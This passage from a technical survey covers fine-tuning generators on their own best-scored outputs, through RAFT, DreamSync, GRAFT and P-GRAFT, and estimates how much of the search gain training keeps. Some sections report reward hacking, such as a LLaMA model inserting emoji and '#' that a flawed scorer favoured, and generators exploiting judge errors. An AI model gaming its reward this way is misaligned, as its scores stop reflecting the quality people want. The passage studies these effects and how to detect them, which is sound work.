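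The aesthetic score is weak evidence here as well. Dong and colleagues used the same predictor to select the training images and score the results, and its score does not depend on the prompt. They do not report the average score of the original model's best-of-20 images, so the share of the best-of-20 gain that the fine-tuned model retained is unknown. Xu and colleagues, the developers of ImageReward, did not reproduce RAFT's gains in their tests.

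A second experiment used prompts where Stable Diffusion captured the style but left out the object. For "Monet style cat", the original model mostly painted Monet-like scenes with no cat, while every picture shown after RAFT had one. The reward was a CLIP score, and images were generated at the normal size of 512 by 512. The listed settings are one prompt per round, one image kept out of 20, and 800 training steps. Training that long on so few pictures can teach a model to add the missing cat, but the result is little evidence of whether the model follows prompts better in general.

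### 8.4 minutes against 415

The final version of the paper compares RAFT with DDPO, the policy-gradient method that Black and colleagues introduced in 2023. On the small-image task, RAFT took 8.4 minutes to train and DDPO took 415 minutes, about 49 times as long.

Much of this difference comes from how the methods learn. DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision and adjusts its probability according to the final reward, so it has to compute gradients for many steps of each image, including images that score poorly. RAFT discards 19 out of 20 images and takes ordinary training steps on the rest, without retracing how the model made them.

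The comparison shows that the loop can repair a simple, shared fault in very little training time, but the factor of 49 applies to one task with ten short prompts. Training times depend heavily on the settings and on when each run stops, and a method that gets most of the gain quickly may still reach a lower final reward on a large, varied set of prompts.

### How much LLaMA retained

The language experiments include the measurement that is missing for images. Dong and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and a collection of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first fine-tuned LLaMA on the preferred replies from 112,000 of these conversations, then ran RAFT with a three-billion-parameter reward model that picked the reply people preferred in about 76% of validation pairs.

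Before RAFT, the fine-tuned model had an average reward of 0.772. With K = 8 and a sampling temperature of 1, the first round's best-of-8 answers averaged 2.48. Single answers from the final model averaged 2.143. The retained share, measured from the original model against the first round's search, is therefore

(2.143 − 0.772) ÷ (2.48 − 0.772) = 1.371 ÷ 1.708 = 80%

This share is probably too high. Dong and colleagues tested the models at a temperature of 0.7, so the figures of 0.772 and 2.143 come from less random sampling than the figure of 2.48. More random sampling tends to produce worse answers on average, so at a temperature of 1 the true starting mean would be lower than 0.772 and the search gain larger than 1.708. In the run that used 0.7 for both search and testing, the share is lower. Across the runs with lower temperatures or with K = 32, the shares range from roughly 54% to 66%.

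The share can be lower at K = 32 even if the model is no worse, because best-of-32 gains more than best-of-8. For normally distributed rewards, the gains are 2.07 and 1.42 standard deviations, so a trained model with a share of 80% against best-of-8 would have a share of 55% against best-of-32.

The K = 8 run took about 15 to 18 rounds to reach even the 80%, while one perfect round would have reached a reward of 2.48. If rewards were normally distributed, the final model's gain would match that from picking the best of about five of the original model's answers, whereas fifteen perfect rounds would have matched picking the best of 35 trillion.

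Several things could explain the gap from the ideal, and the averages cannot separate them. Each round gave the model just two passes over 2,048 answers, which is too little to learn everything that sets the best-scoring answers apart. Some of those answers' advantage also came from luck or scoring errors, which do not carry over. Later rounds may also have approached a practical limit on the reward.

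The result may not apply to image generators, which train on a bound instead of exact probabilities. However, the LLaMA figures show that a model can end up below the first round's best-of-8 even after many rounds, so more rounds do not guarantee a high retained share.

### When more rounds make the model worse

In an early version of the language experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers that contained emoji or the symbol #. The language model soon began inserting both at random. Dong and colleagues noticed because the selected answers were quickly becoming less varied. They fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before training, which is easy to do when selection and training are separate stages.

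The formula for perfect rounds shows why such a flaw can spread fast. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a feature that the scorer always ranks first. The chance that the winner has it is 1 − 0.99^8, or 8%, in the first round of best-of-8. In the second round it is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, and in the third it is over 99%. Real training is slower, but a flaw that looks negligible in the first batch of winners can dominate a few rounds later, so a single inspection after the first round would probably miss it.

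Less obvious errors can build up too. To study them, Dong and colleagues trained two weaker reward models, based on the small language models GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They ran RAFT with K = 16 using each one, and tracked the score from the stronger three-billion-parameter reward model, which played no part in selection. Both scores rose at first, but later the stronger model's score fell while the score used for selection kept rising or stayed roughly level. The same pattern appeared with PPO.

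The damage was much greater with the GPT-2 scorer, which agreed less with the stronger model. With that scorer, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO on both scores, then lost much of the gain as training continued. A better scorer therefore raises the peak and reduces how much of the gain is lost by training past it.

The decline typically began when the score used for selection levelled off or started rising more slowly. This fits the arithmetic of perfect rounds, in which later rounds bring less reward for the same amount of drift. Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early for this reason. A commenter on *An alternative of PPO towards alignment* objected that the method does not limit how badly it can exploit errors in the reward model. Early stopping does not provide such a limit, because it depends on noticing the slowdown in time, and an error as easy to exploit as the emoji can take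 over while the reward is still rising fast.

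## DreamSync: three rounds with two filters

RAFT's main image experiment used ten one-word prompts and a single scorer. In *DreamSync*, published later in 2023, Sun, Fu and colleagues from Google and three universities ran the loop on thousands of varied prompts with two scorers, one for whether a picture matches its prompt and one for how good it looks. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, the strongest openly released generator at the time.

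### Prompts that come with questions

PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote the prompts. Sun and colleagues gave it five handwritten examples and a category, such as counting or food, and asked for similar prompts. They repeated this with other examples until they had 28,250 prompts. PaLM 2 then wrote questions with known answers for each prompt and removed those without a clear answer. For a prompt about six baseball players who each hold a sheep, the questions include how many players there are and how many sheep.

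In each round, the generator makes eight images per prompt. BLIP-2, a visual question-answering model, answers the prompt's questions about each image, and the share of correct answers is the faithfulness score. A second model, VILA, scores each image's aesthetics. An image passes if it scores at least 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 for aesthetics. If several images for a prompt pass, only the one with the highest VILA score enters the training set, so that easy prompts are not overrepresented.

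An image for a prompt with fewer than ten questions passes the first threshold only if every answer is correct, because even one wrong answer out of nine gives a score of 0.89. Prompts have 8.5 questions on average.

According to the published settings, each round generated 80,000 images from 10,000 prompts, and 2,000 to 3,000 of those images were used for training. Sun and colleagues then trained a LoRA addition of rank 128 (the width of its thin matrices) for 2,500 steps. For SDXL, this took about four hours on four graphics cards.

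DreamSync tested each filter's contribution by running one round on SDXL with each filter removed in turn. It evaluated the results with VILA and on TIFA, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts that uses the same question-answering method.

| Filters | TIFA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL, no training | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| Questions only | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Aesthetics only | 83.8 | 61.7 |
| Both | 84.7 | 62.8 |

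Adding the aesthetic filter to the question filter barely reduced faithfulness and nearly doubled the aesthetic gain. The question filter alone raised the aesthetic score slightly more than the aesthetic filter alone did. Sun and colleagues suggest that images that match their prompts may also look better.

Sun and colleagues did not run a control trained on randomly chosen images, though such training had been enough to improve counting in Li and colleagues' experiment with seeds. The aesthetics-only run partly makes up for this. It trained on SDXL's own images of these prompts without checking their content, and it gained just 0.3 points on TIFA. Most of the 1.2-point gain with both filters therefore probably came from the question filter.

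### Prompts the model almost never gets right

A prompt can only contribute to training if at least one of its images passes. If each image passes with probability δ, the chance that at least one of K images does is

1 − (1 − δ)^K

The first success takes 1/δ images on average, so K has to grow in proportion to 1/δ. With eight images, a prompt with δ = 0.1 yields a training image 57% of the time, and one with δ = 0.01 does so 7.7% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% would take 29 images for the first prompt and 299 for the second.

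The training set therefore contains more images for prompts the model can already handle. Suppose half of 10,000 prompts have δ = 0.1 and half have δ = 0.01. The easier half would supply about 2,850 training images and the harder half about 390, or 12% of the total, even though no prompt supplies more than one.

Later rounds can reach some of the hard prompts if skills learned on other prompts transfer to them. If training on other prompts raises δ from 0.01 to 0.02, the chance that a hard prompt yields a training image rises from 7.7% to 15%. But if the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, doubling that rate makes no practical difference. Sun and colleagues therefore do not expect the method to help a model whose images never match their prompts.

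The DreamSync paper estimated δ at 0.1 to 0.2, because Karthik, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, had found that five to ten samples usually include a good image. That estimate was too high for these filters. It implied that 57% to 83% of prompts would yield a training image, but only 26.55% did in the first round on SDXL, according to the published version of the paper (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2025). If every prompt had the same δ, that figure would imply a value of about 0.04, but some prompts produce passing images easily and others hardly ever do.

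So few images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 passed that Sun and colleagues lowered the thresholds for that model to 0.85 and 0.5. At 0.85, an image can fail one question if its prompt has at least seven. The lower thresholds bring in more prompts, but the model also trains on more images with mistakes.

### What each round added

| SDXL | Original | After one round | After three rounds | First round's share of the gain |
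|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 83.5 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 71% |
| Aesthetic score | 60.9 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 56% |

The second and third rounds together added 0.5 points to the TIFA score and 1.5 to the aesthetic score. For comparison, if rewards were normally distributed, the first of three perfect rounds of best-of-8 would produce 47% of the total gain.

The shares are approximate because the one-round scores come from the test of the filters and the three-round scores from the main comparison. The main comparison used four seeds, but Sun and colleagues do not say how many the filter test used. The original SDXL has the same scores in both, which suggests that both used the same test prompts and scoring. Rounding alone could put the TIFA share between 65% and 76%. In a workshop abstract on the same method, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) give slightly different total gains of 1.77 and 3.76 points,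 which would lower the shares to 68% and 51%.

The pass rate also rose more slowly after the first round of training. The share of prompts with a passing image was 26.55% in the first round, 29.77% in the second and 30.90% in the third. Each round generates its images before it trains, so these figures describe SDXL after zero, one and two rounds of training. The first round of training raised the pass rate by 3.2 points and the second by 1.1. There is no pass rate for the final model.

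Sun and colleagues do not report the average score of the selected images, so the share of the gain from selection that training retained is unknown. Karthik and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated ten images for each of about 1,000 prompts and used ImageReward to pick one. This raised the TIFA score from 71.6% to about 80%, a gain of almost nine points. On a set of photo captions, which are easier, the gain was six points. Three rounds of DreamSync raised the same generator's single-image score by one point, from 76.6 to 77.6. If selection would also have gained six to nine points on DreamSync's test prompts, training retained between 11% and 17% of that gain.

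That is far less than the share of at least 63% in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Their prompts all followed a few templates, so what the model learned from one applied directly to many others. PaLM 2's prompts range from woolen puppies playing tennis to a scarecrow made of ice sculptures, so training on a good image for one prompt helps the model less with the others.

### Why the gains shrank

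Sun and colleagues write that the loop could in principle run indefinitely, but that they stopped after three rounds because of diminishing returns. They do not report a fourth round or test what caused the slowdown. It has at least four possible causes, and more than one could apply.

The gain from search may have shrunk as the model improved, and it should have shrunk more for DreamSync's question filter than for its aesthetic filter. Once all eight images for a prompt get every answer right, the question filter no longer affects which one enters the training set, but DreamSync still picks the one with the highest VILA score. This would explain why the first round supplied a larger share of the faithfulness gain than of the aesthetic gain.

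Many prompts may never have entered the training set. Even in the third round, 69% of prompts had no passing image, so the model was still training mostly on things it could already draw. Karthik and colleagues found that picking from ten images often fails to fix written words, exact counts and spatial relations, so prompts that require these would tend to drop out.

The generator's own limits may restrict how much DreamSync can improve it. For "The eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye. Each round made the picture look more like Jupiter, but it was still wrong after the third. After three rounds, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 77.6 on TIFA, still well below the 83.5 that SDXL scored before any DreamSync training.

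The judge may also have rejected good images. When Sun and colleagues replaced BLIP-2 with PaLI, another question-answering model, the original SDXL's TIFA score rose from 83.5 to 90.09. This suggests that the two models often disagree about the same kind of picture. Small error rates add up under a strict threshold. If a judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct detail, a perfect image with eight questions gets full marks only 66% of the time.

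Judges also make the opposite mistake. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' answers to 1,810 questions about images with human answers. The two most accurate models agreed with the human on 92% to 93% of questions, but still accepted 15% to 19% of the details that the human had marked as wrong.

The pass rates suggest that missing prompts are probably part of the explanation, but they cannot show whether the images failed because they were bad or because BLIP-2 misjudged them. Generating 64 images per prompt instead of eight would help to separate the effect of missing prompts from other causes. A prompt with δ = 0.01 would then yield a training image 47% of the time, and if the gains picked up again, missing prompts were the main limit. Having people check a sample of rejected images would show how much BLIP-2's errors contributed.

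### Held-out tests

BLIP-2 both chose the training images and scored the TIFA test, so the model could have learned to produce pictures that BLIP-2 misreads and so scores too highly. Sun and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

DreamSync first rescored the TIFA images with PaLI. SDXL's score rose from 90.09 to 92.02 after training, a gain of 1.93 points, compared with 1.7 under BLIP-2. If the model had mainly learned to exploit BLIP-2's errors, the gain should have been smaller with PaLI.

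The next test also changed the prompts. DSG has 1,060 prompts from ten sources, including whole paragraphs and requests from real users, while the training prompts generated by PaLM 2 were mostly single sentences. With PaLI as the judge, SDXL's score rose from 83.4 to 86.3 and Stable Diffusion 1.4's from 72.0 to 73.2.

The trained models also scored higher on ImageReward, which DreamSync did not use for filtering. SDXL's average rose from 0.878 to 1.020 on the TIFA prompts and from 0.702 to 0.837 on DSG.

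Three human raters then answered about eight DSG questions for each image, with half a point for "unsure". SDXL's images scored 70.9% before training and 74.3% after. PaLI's scores had been about 12 points higher than the raters', but they rose by nearly the same amount, 2.9 points compared with 3.4. The published version highlights an 18.5% gain in text rendering. This is a relative increase, from a score of 0.27 to 0.32, so most of the written words were still wrong.

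The improvement was hard to see when comparing whole images. Three of the researchers compared 200 pairs of images, one from the original SDXL and one from the trained model, and chose the one that matched the prompt better. The trained model received 50.08% of the points and the original 49.92%. All three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts, and for most prompts they could not tell which image was better. A gain of 3.4 points amounts to about one more correct detail in every four images, which is easy to miss.

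These tests are good evidence that three rounds did not over-fit SDXL to the question filter. The evidence on aesthetics is much weaker because VILA both selected the images and measured the 3.4-point aesthetic gain, and the human raters answered questions only about content. Sun and colleagues also noticed that some of the trained model's images had lost texture and shadow detail, such as the carving on a temple front. They did not measure how common this was or whether it grew from round to round. The experiments on curated images address that question more directly.

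### A rerun on newer generators

In 2026, Ban and colleagues ran three rounds of a similar loop on two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They used 10,000 prompts from real users and again generated eight images per prompt. A newer vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered the questions, and PickScore, a preference model built on CLIP, scored the aesthetics. To pass, an image had to reach that round's median on both scores. Because the threshold is reset each round, some images always pass, however weak the generator is.

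They tested the results on 310 very long prompts with about 30 questions each, because the best commercial generators now score between 0.84 and 0.95 on DSG. On these prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 0.328 to 0.351 and FLUX from 0.446 to 0.492. On DPG-Bench, FLUX rose from 0.902 to 0.918, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.894 to 0.891.

Both models went through three rounds, but the FLUX result comes from the third and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 result from the second. Ban and colleagues do not explain why. If they reported each model's best round, the third round did not help Stable Diffusion 3.5.

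Reinforcement learning with the same two scorers raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 0.405 and FLUX to 0.529, so the generators' limits do not explain why the loop gained so little in this case.

Human voters preferred the reinforcement-learning version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the DreamSync version in 64.9% of 211 votes, and to the untrained model in 55.9% of 760 votes. No votes compared the DreamSync version with the untrained model directly, but these figures suggest that DreamSync's loop made the pictures less appealing, even though they matched the hardest prompts slightly better.

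The order of the two scores may be part of the reason. Sun and colleagues kept the most attractive of the faithful images, whereas Ban and colleagues kept the most faithful image that passed and used PickScore only to break ties. In comparisons by an automatic judge, Ban and colleagues' DreamSync model lost to the reinforcement-learning version more often on aesthetics (74.2%) than on faithfulness (63.7%). Ban and colleagues also generated the images at 1024 by 1024 pixels but trained at 512 by 512, which may have lost some fine detail.

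## GRAFT and P-GRAFT: what selection teaches and how much is learned

RAFT keeps the best image for each prompt, while DreamSync keeps only images that pass two filters. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues (2025) worked out what a generator would learn from such rules if training were perfect. They call the general method GRAFT, short for "generalized rejection sampling fine-tuning". They used Stable Diffusion 2 to test both GRAFT and P-GRAFT, a variant that trains only the early denoising steps.

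### The reward behind a selection rule

Suppose a rule keeps some of the images that the original model makes for a prompt. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an image among the kept ones is

new probability = old probability × acceptance probability ÷ a constant

The acceptance probability is the chance that the rule keeps that particular image, and the constant is the share of all images that it keeps. HIVE's formula for the distribution that maximises mean reward minus T × KL divergence has the same shape, with exp(reward ÷ T) in place of the acceptance probability. The two distributions are identical when

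reward ÷ T = log(acceptance probability)

The kept images therefore follow the ideal distribution for a KL-penalised problem, but with a reshaped reward in place of the original one.

Every selection rule has some reshaped reward, even one that keeps the worst images, so this result alone doesn't show that selection favours higher rewards. But if a higher score never lowers an image's acceptance probability, the reshaped reward never falls as the original reward rises. Selection then favours higher rewards, with a built-in penalty for moving away from the original model.

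In best-of-n, an image wins if the other n − 1 images all score lower. With F(r) again the probability that a single image scores r or less, the acceptance probability is F(r)^(n−1), so

reshaped reward ÷ T = (n − 1) × log F(r)

The paper's text gives the factor as n (which it writes as M), but its general formula gives n − 1. The case n = 1 confirms n − 1, because selecting from a single image should have no effect, and the reshaped reward is zero only with that factor.

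The general formula covers rules that keep the top K of M images. The table shows how often four such rules keep an image, depending on where it ranks among all the images the model could produce for the prompt.

| Image's rank | Best of 4 | Top 25 of 100 | Top 10 of 100 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75th percentile | 42% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 90th percentile | 73% | 100% | 46% | 0.003% |
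| 99th percentile | 97% | 100% | 100% | 37% |

Best-of-4 and top 25 of 100 both keep a quarter of the images, but the model learns different things from them. In a group of four, a mediocre image sometimes wins because the other three are worse. In a pool of 100, that almost never happens, so taking the top 25 works like a sharp cutoff.

The reshaped reward for best-of-n is also bounded above, because log F(r) can't exceed zero. If a scorer gives a garish image an extremely high score, best-of-n treats it like any other top-ranked image. This protection is limited, because best-of-n still selects the garish image whenever the model produces it.

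### A KL penalty without likelihoods

Because a diffusion model gives no exact probability for a finished image, reinforcement-learning methods that penalise drift usually add up the divergence over all the denoising steps. This sum is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, and it can be larger because two models can reach the same images by different routes. Penalising the sum therefore also discourages changes that don't affect the images.

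Selection avoids the problem because the candidates are sampled from the original model, so how often an image appears among them already reflects its probability under that model. An image the model hardly ever makes will hardly ever be a candidate, however well it would score.

However, the rule sets the strength of the penalty, so changing the strength means changing the rule. Perfect training on best-of-4 images would give a KL divergence of 0.64, and on best-of-100 images 3.6. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* explains that the formula behind these values can greatly overestimate the divergence when outputs repeat. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any n.

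Tied scores also weaken selection and are common with some scorers. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model rate candidates from 1 to 10, and more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place. Anil and colleagues used VQAScore, which is a probability, so exact ties should be rare.

A more serious limitation is that the result describes the selected images rather than the trained model. The model shares the images' properties only as far as it learns to reproduce them.

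### Training only the early steps

A diffusion model reaches each picture through a series of partly denoised states. P-GRAFT uses these states as training data:

1. Generate images with the original model and save a partly denoised state of each, for example after three quarters of the steps.
2. Score the finished images and select the best as usual.
3. Train a LoRA addition on the saved states of the selected images, using only noise levels at least as high as theirs.
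4. To make a new picture, run the trained model up to the same point, then switch off the LoRA addition and let the original model finish.

During training, the program adds noise to the saved state instead of the finished image. The network must still estimate the noise relative to the finished image, as in ordinary training.

How much P-GRAFT can gain depends on how well the saved state predicts the final reward. If the state carries no information about the reward, selecting states is no better than picking them at random, and perfect training leaves the model unchanged. If the state fully determines the reward, P-GRAFT and GRAFT have the same target distribution. In between, P-GRAFT loses the part of a selected sample's advantage that came from randomness in the late steps.

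With perfect training, GRAFT would reach at least as high a reward as P-GRAFT. P-GRAFT can do better in practice only if early steps are easier to learn.

Anil and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The variance comes from assigning a finished image's score to an early state, which could have led to many different scores. They prove that this uncertainty never decreases as the saved state gets noisier. The bias is the network's error from having to learn a complicated function, and they argue that this error shrinks at high noise levels.

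The argument starts from pure noise, where the ideal output is a very simple function of the input. At lower noise levels, the ideal output departs further from that function. If a noisy image is a × clean image + b × noise, the total squared departure over all noise levels above that image's is at most a² ÷ b² times the total over all levels below it. When noise makes up 90% of the mix (b² = 0.9), the total above is at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%, of the total below.

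This makes the argument plausible but doesn't settle it. Stable Diffusion already handles the late steps well, and fine-tuning only has to learn a change to them, which can be simple even if the function being changed is complicated.

### When the score is settled

Anil and colleagues measured how much the final VQAScore still varies at different points in denoising. They used the prompts from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 1,600 requests written by professional designers. About half of these need counting, comparison or logic, as in "three flowers on the ground; one red, another yellow, and the third blue". At the start, the variance of the final score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.0193. It had fallen by 59% after a quarter of the steps and by 90% after three quarters.

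They then compared fine-tuning the early steps with fine-tuning the later ones, where the original model runs first and the fine-tuned model finishes. The table shows mean VQAScores, multiplied by 100, for models trained on best-of-100 images.

| Point of the switch | Variance still left | Trained model runs first | Trained model runs last |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a quarter of the steps | 0.0080 | 68.89 | 70.20 |
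| After half | 0.0039 | 70.97 | 68.05 |
| After three quarters | 0.0019 | 71.79 | 67.05 |

The original model scored 66.32, and GRAFT, which uses the trained model throughout, scored 71.20. Training only the first half of the steps produced 95% of GRAFT's gain, while using the trained model only for the second half produced 35%. Using it only for the last quarter added 0.7 points.

The first quarter of the steps matters less than one would expect from the variances. When the original model ran those steps and the trained model ran the rest, the result still kept 80% of GRAFT's gain. Later steps can evidently correct some of the errors from a poor start.

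Work on reinforcement learning for flow-matching models supports the emphasis on early steps. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) found that the spread of rewards closely follows the noise level at which the random choices occur. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) concentrates training on early steps because later steps brought relatively minor improvements.

The best switching point probably depends on the reward. According to *Training-Free Hidden-State Refinement for Flow-Matching Image Generators* (2026), high-noise steps strongly influence content and layout, while low-noise steps mainly sharpen details. VQAScore measures content, so it is largely determined early in denoising. A reward for texture might be determined much later, and P-GRAFT would then miss more of what distinguishes the selected images.

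Anil and colleagues also trained a diffusion model to generate stable molecules, where stability is settled late in denoising. The variance in stability had fallen by only 2% halfway through denoising and by 37% after three quarters of the steps. Training the first three quarters of the steps still raised the share of stable molecules from 90.5% to 92.6%, while GRAFT reached only 90.8% with nine times as many rounds of sampling. The states saved at the three-quarter point already carried a lot of information about stability, and Anil and colleagues attribute GRAFT's small gain to the difficulty of learning the later steps.

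For images, the advantage was smaller but consistent. It was 0.6 points with best-of-100 and about 1.4 points when the training set included the top 10 or top 25 of 100 samples. Changing the width of the LoRA matrices changed P-GRAFT's score by at most 0.4 points, so the larger differences are unlikely to be noise.

P-GRAFT differs from GRAFT both in its training data and in which model runs the last steps. Running GRAFT's model for the first three quarters of the steps and the original model for the rest would separate the two effects, but Anil and colleagues did not report that test.

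### Results on new prompts

The main comparison used models trained on the top 10 of 100 images for each GenAI-Bench prompt. Anil and colleagues tested them on the same prompts and on two sets of new prompts. The P-GRAFT row shows results for training on the first three quarters of the steps.

| Model | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.87 | 69.20 | 73.49 |
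| DDPO | 65.70 | 68.03 | 72.13 |
| GRAFT | 70.51 | 75.69 | 79.85 |
| P-GRAFT | 71.94 | 76.12 | 80.96 |

GRAFT gained 3.6 points on its training prompts and more than six on each of the unseen sets. Memorising good images for particular prompts can't explain that pattern. It is unclear why the unseen prompts improved more. GenAI-Bench is a hard set, but difficulty may not explain its larger gain, because its basic and advanced prompts improved by similar amounts in the best-of-100 run, 4.8 and 5.1 points.

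These tests used held-out prompts but the same scorer as training. Every number in the table is a VQAScore, even in the GenEval column, although GenEval has its own checks for objects and counts. *GenAI-Bench* reports that VQAScore miscounts large groups, overlooks small details and misreads ambiguous wording, all errors that a generator could exploit. Anil and colleagues report no human ratings or other image scores, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning taught the generator to exploit these errors.

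The experiment on page layouts does show some drift. Both methods aligned the elements of a page better, but FID rose from 8.3 to 10.7 with GRAFT and to 9.9 with P-GRAFT.

DDPO, a policy-gradient method from 2023, scored below the original model on all three sets. Its developers had used at most 400 prompts, and Anil and colleagues attribute the result to using many more prompts here. In one configuration, the reward rose briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. Adding a KL penalty and a running average reward for each prompt stabilized training, but the gains stayed small.

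With best-of-4, GRAFT also needed far fewer gradient calculations than DDPO, 2,000 compared with 100,000, and still scored higher. This is good evidence that selection works well on a large, varied prompt set, but weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, since newer methods clearly beat the DreamSync loop in Ban and colleagues' rerun.

### How much a larger search adds

Anil and colleagues also varied the selection rule on GenAI-Bench. The table compares the learned gains with the gain selection itself would produce if scores followed a normal distribution. P-GRAFT's figures are for its best switching point.

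| Rule | Images kept | Expected search gain (standard deviations) | GRAFT gain (points) | P-GRAFT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1,600 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Top 25 of 100 | 40,000 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Top 10 of 100 | 16,000 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Best of 100 | 1,600 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Best-of-4 and best-of-100 make the cleanest comparison because both runs trained on one image per prompt for ten passes. GRAFT reached 69.41 with best-of-4 and 71.20 with best-of-100. Best-of-100 generated 25 times as many images, which should have raised the search gain by a factor of about 2.4, but the learned gain rose only by a factor of 1.6.

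The search also normally has diminishing returns. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) used a different kind of image generator and measured the best score among up to 500 images per prompt. That score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each equal improvement required several times as many images.

Keeping more images from the same pool did not help. The top-25 run had 25 times as much training data as the best-of-100 run and took 25 times as many optimiser steps, but GRAFT gained 1.2 points less. The additional images were worse on average, and that apparently mattered more than their number. P-GRAFT lost less from including them, perhaps because this much longer training did not change its late denoising steps.

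On a second training set, T2I-CompBench++, GRAFT gained less from a larger search. Its score on validation prompts rose 6.7 points with best-of-4 and 4.9 with the top 10 of 100. The stricter rule also kept ten times as many images, so overtraining could explain the difference, but Anil and colleagues did not test this. Their results therefore do not establish that a larger search always teaches more.

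Selecting from a larger pool can also produce worse pictures. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compared the best of 16, 64 and 256 images under five reward models. When BLIP-2 scored the images, picture quality fell as the pool grew. Some of the images selected using ImageReward showed objects that were only partly visible.

None of the GRAFT runs trained on randomly chosen images, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with selection. The two runs with one image per prompt allow a rough estimate of that part. A straight line through their learned gains, plotted against the expected search gains, gives a learned gain of about 1.8 points where the search gain is zero. The estimate would be lower if the learned gain grows more slowly as selection gets stricter. Selection must account for at least the 1.8-point difference between best-of-4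 and best-of-100, since the runs otherwise used the same amount of training.

### About a fifth of the search gain

Anil and colleagues do not report the average score of the selected images, but their variance measurement can be used to estimate the retained share. This estimate is not in their paper and depends on several assumptions.

A variance of 0.0193 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.139, or 13.9 points on the scale used in the tables. For normally distributed scores, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, a search gain of 14.3 points. GRAFT raised the mean score of single images by 3.1 points, so

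retained share = 3.1 ÷ 14.3 = 22%

By the same reasoning, the better of two images from the original model would gain 7.8 points, more than the 5.5 points P-GRAFT gained from best-of-100. A user willing to generate and score two images would probably do better with the original model.

VQAScore has a maximum of 100, so the scores can't be exactly normally distributed. Assuming normality gives a best-of-100 gain of 35 points and an average of 101, which is impossible. The search gain could have been at most 33.7 points, if every selected image had scored 100, so GRAFT retained at least 14% of it and P-GRAFT at least 16%.

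For best-of-4, the true share could be higher than 22% because scores have a maximum. Suppose nine out of ten images for a prompt score 95 and the tenth scores 50. The standard deviation is 13.5 points, but best-of-4 raises the average score by only 4.5 points, because most images are already near the maximum. The average score on GenAI-Bench is 66, so most of its prompts can't be this easy, but some may be.

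An unusual score distribution can't lower the retained share by much, because the expected best of four is never more than 1.13 standard deviations above the mean for any distribution. If the variance is right, the search gain was at most 15.8 points, so the retained share was at least about 20%.

The variance is less certain. Anil and colleagues computed it from only four images per prompt, and their description suggests that all four started from the same noise. If so, the figure leaves out differences between starting seeds, so the true search gain would be larger and the retained share smaller.

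No measured best-of-4 score for Stable Diffusion 2 on these prompts is available as a check. The closest evidence is from *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which tested particle search on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with GenEval prompts. The search used a different reward, but it raised the mean VQAScore from 62.0 to 74.3. A search gain of 12 to 14 points is therefore realistic for this family of models, although the prompts and search method were different.

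The estimated share is close to the 11% to 17% for DreamSync on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also used varied prompts.

Training on more prompts seems to help. When Anil and colleagues trained on best-of-4 images for 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench++, GRAFT gained 4.1 points on GenAI-Bench, compared with 3.1 when they trained on GenAI-Bench's own 1,600 prompts. The same search estimate gives a retained share of 29% on prompts outside the training set. The two runs used different sampling methods, so the number of prompts may not be the only cause of the difference.

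Some of the gain that the generator fails to learn may not matter to users. In *GenAI-Bench*, people rated SDXL images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. Choosing the best of nine by VQAScore raised the average rating from 3.30 to 3.56, while choosing by the human ratings themselves raised it to 3.95. VQAScore therefore achieved 40% of the possible improvement. Some of its picks scored highly because of scoring errors, which a generator is better off not learning.

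All these gains come from a single round of training. The published algorithm allows several rounds of sampling, but each draws from the original model, and training starts only once the dataset is complete. The results therefore don't show when further rounds of sampling and training would stop helping. A model that has learned a fifth of the search gain probably still produces widely varying images for the same prompt, so a second search would have plenty of room to improve on it.

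## DAV: training on images found by particle search

Best-of-n scores an image only when it is finished, by which time its layout and colours can no longer change. Particle search scores images while they are still forming and drops the weak ones early. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, built a training loop around this kind of search and called it DAV. (Jaewoo Lee, the first author, is not the Lee whose team tested reward-weighted training in 2023.)

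### Selecting while the picture forms

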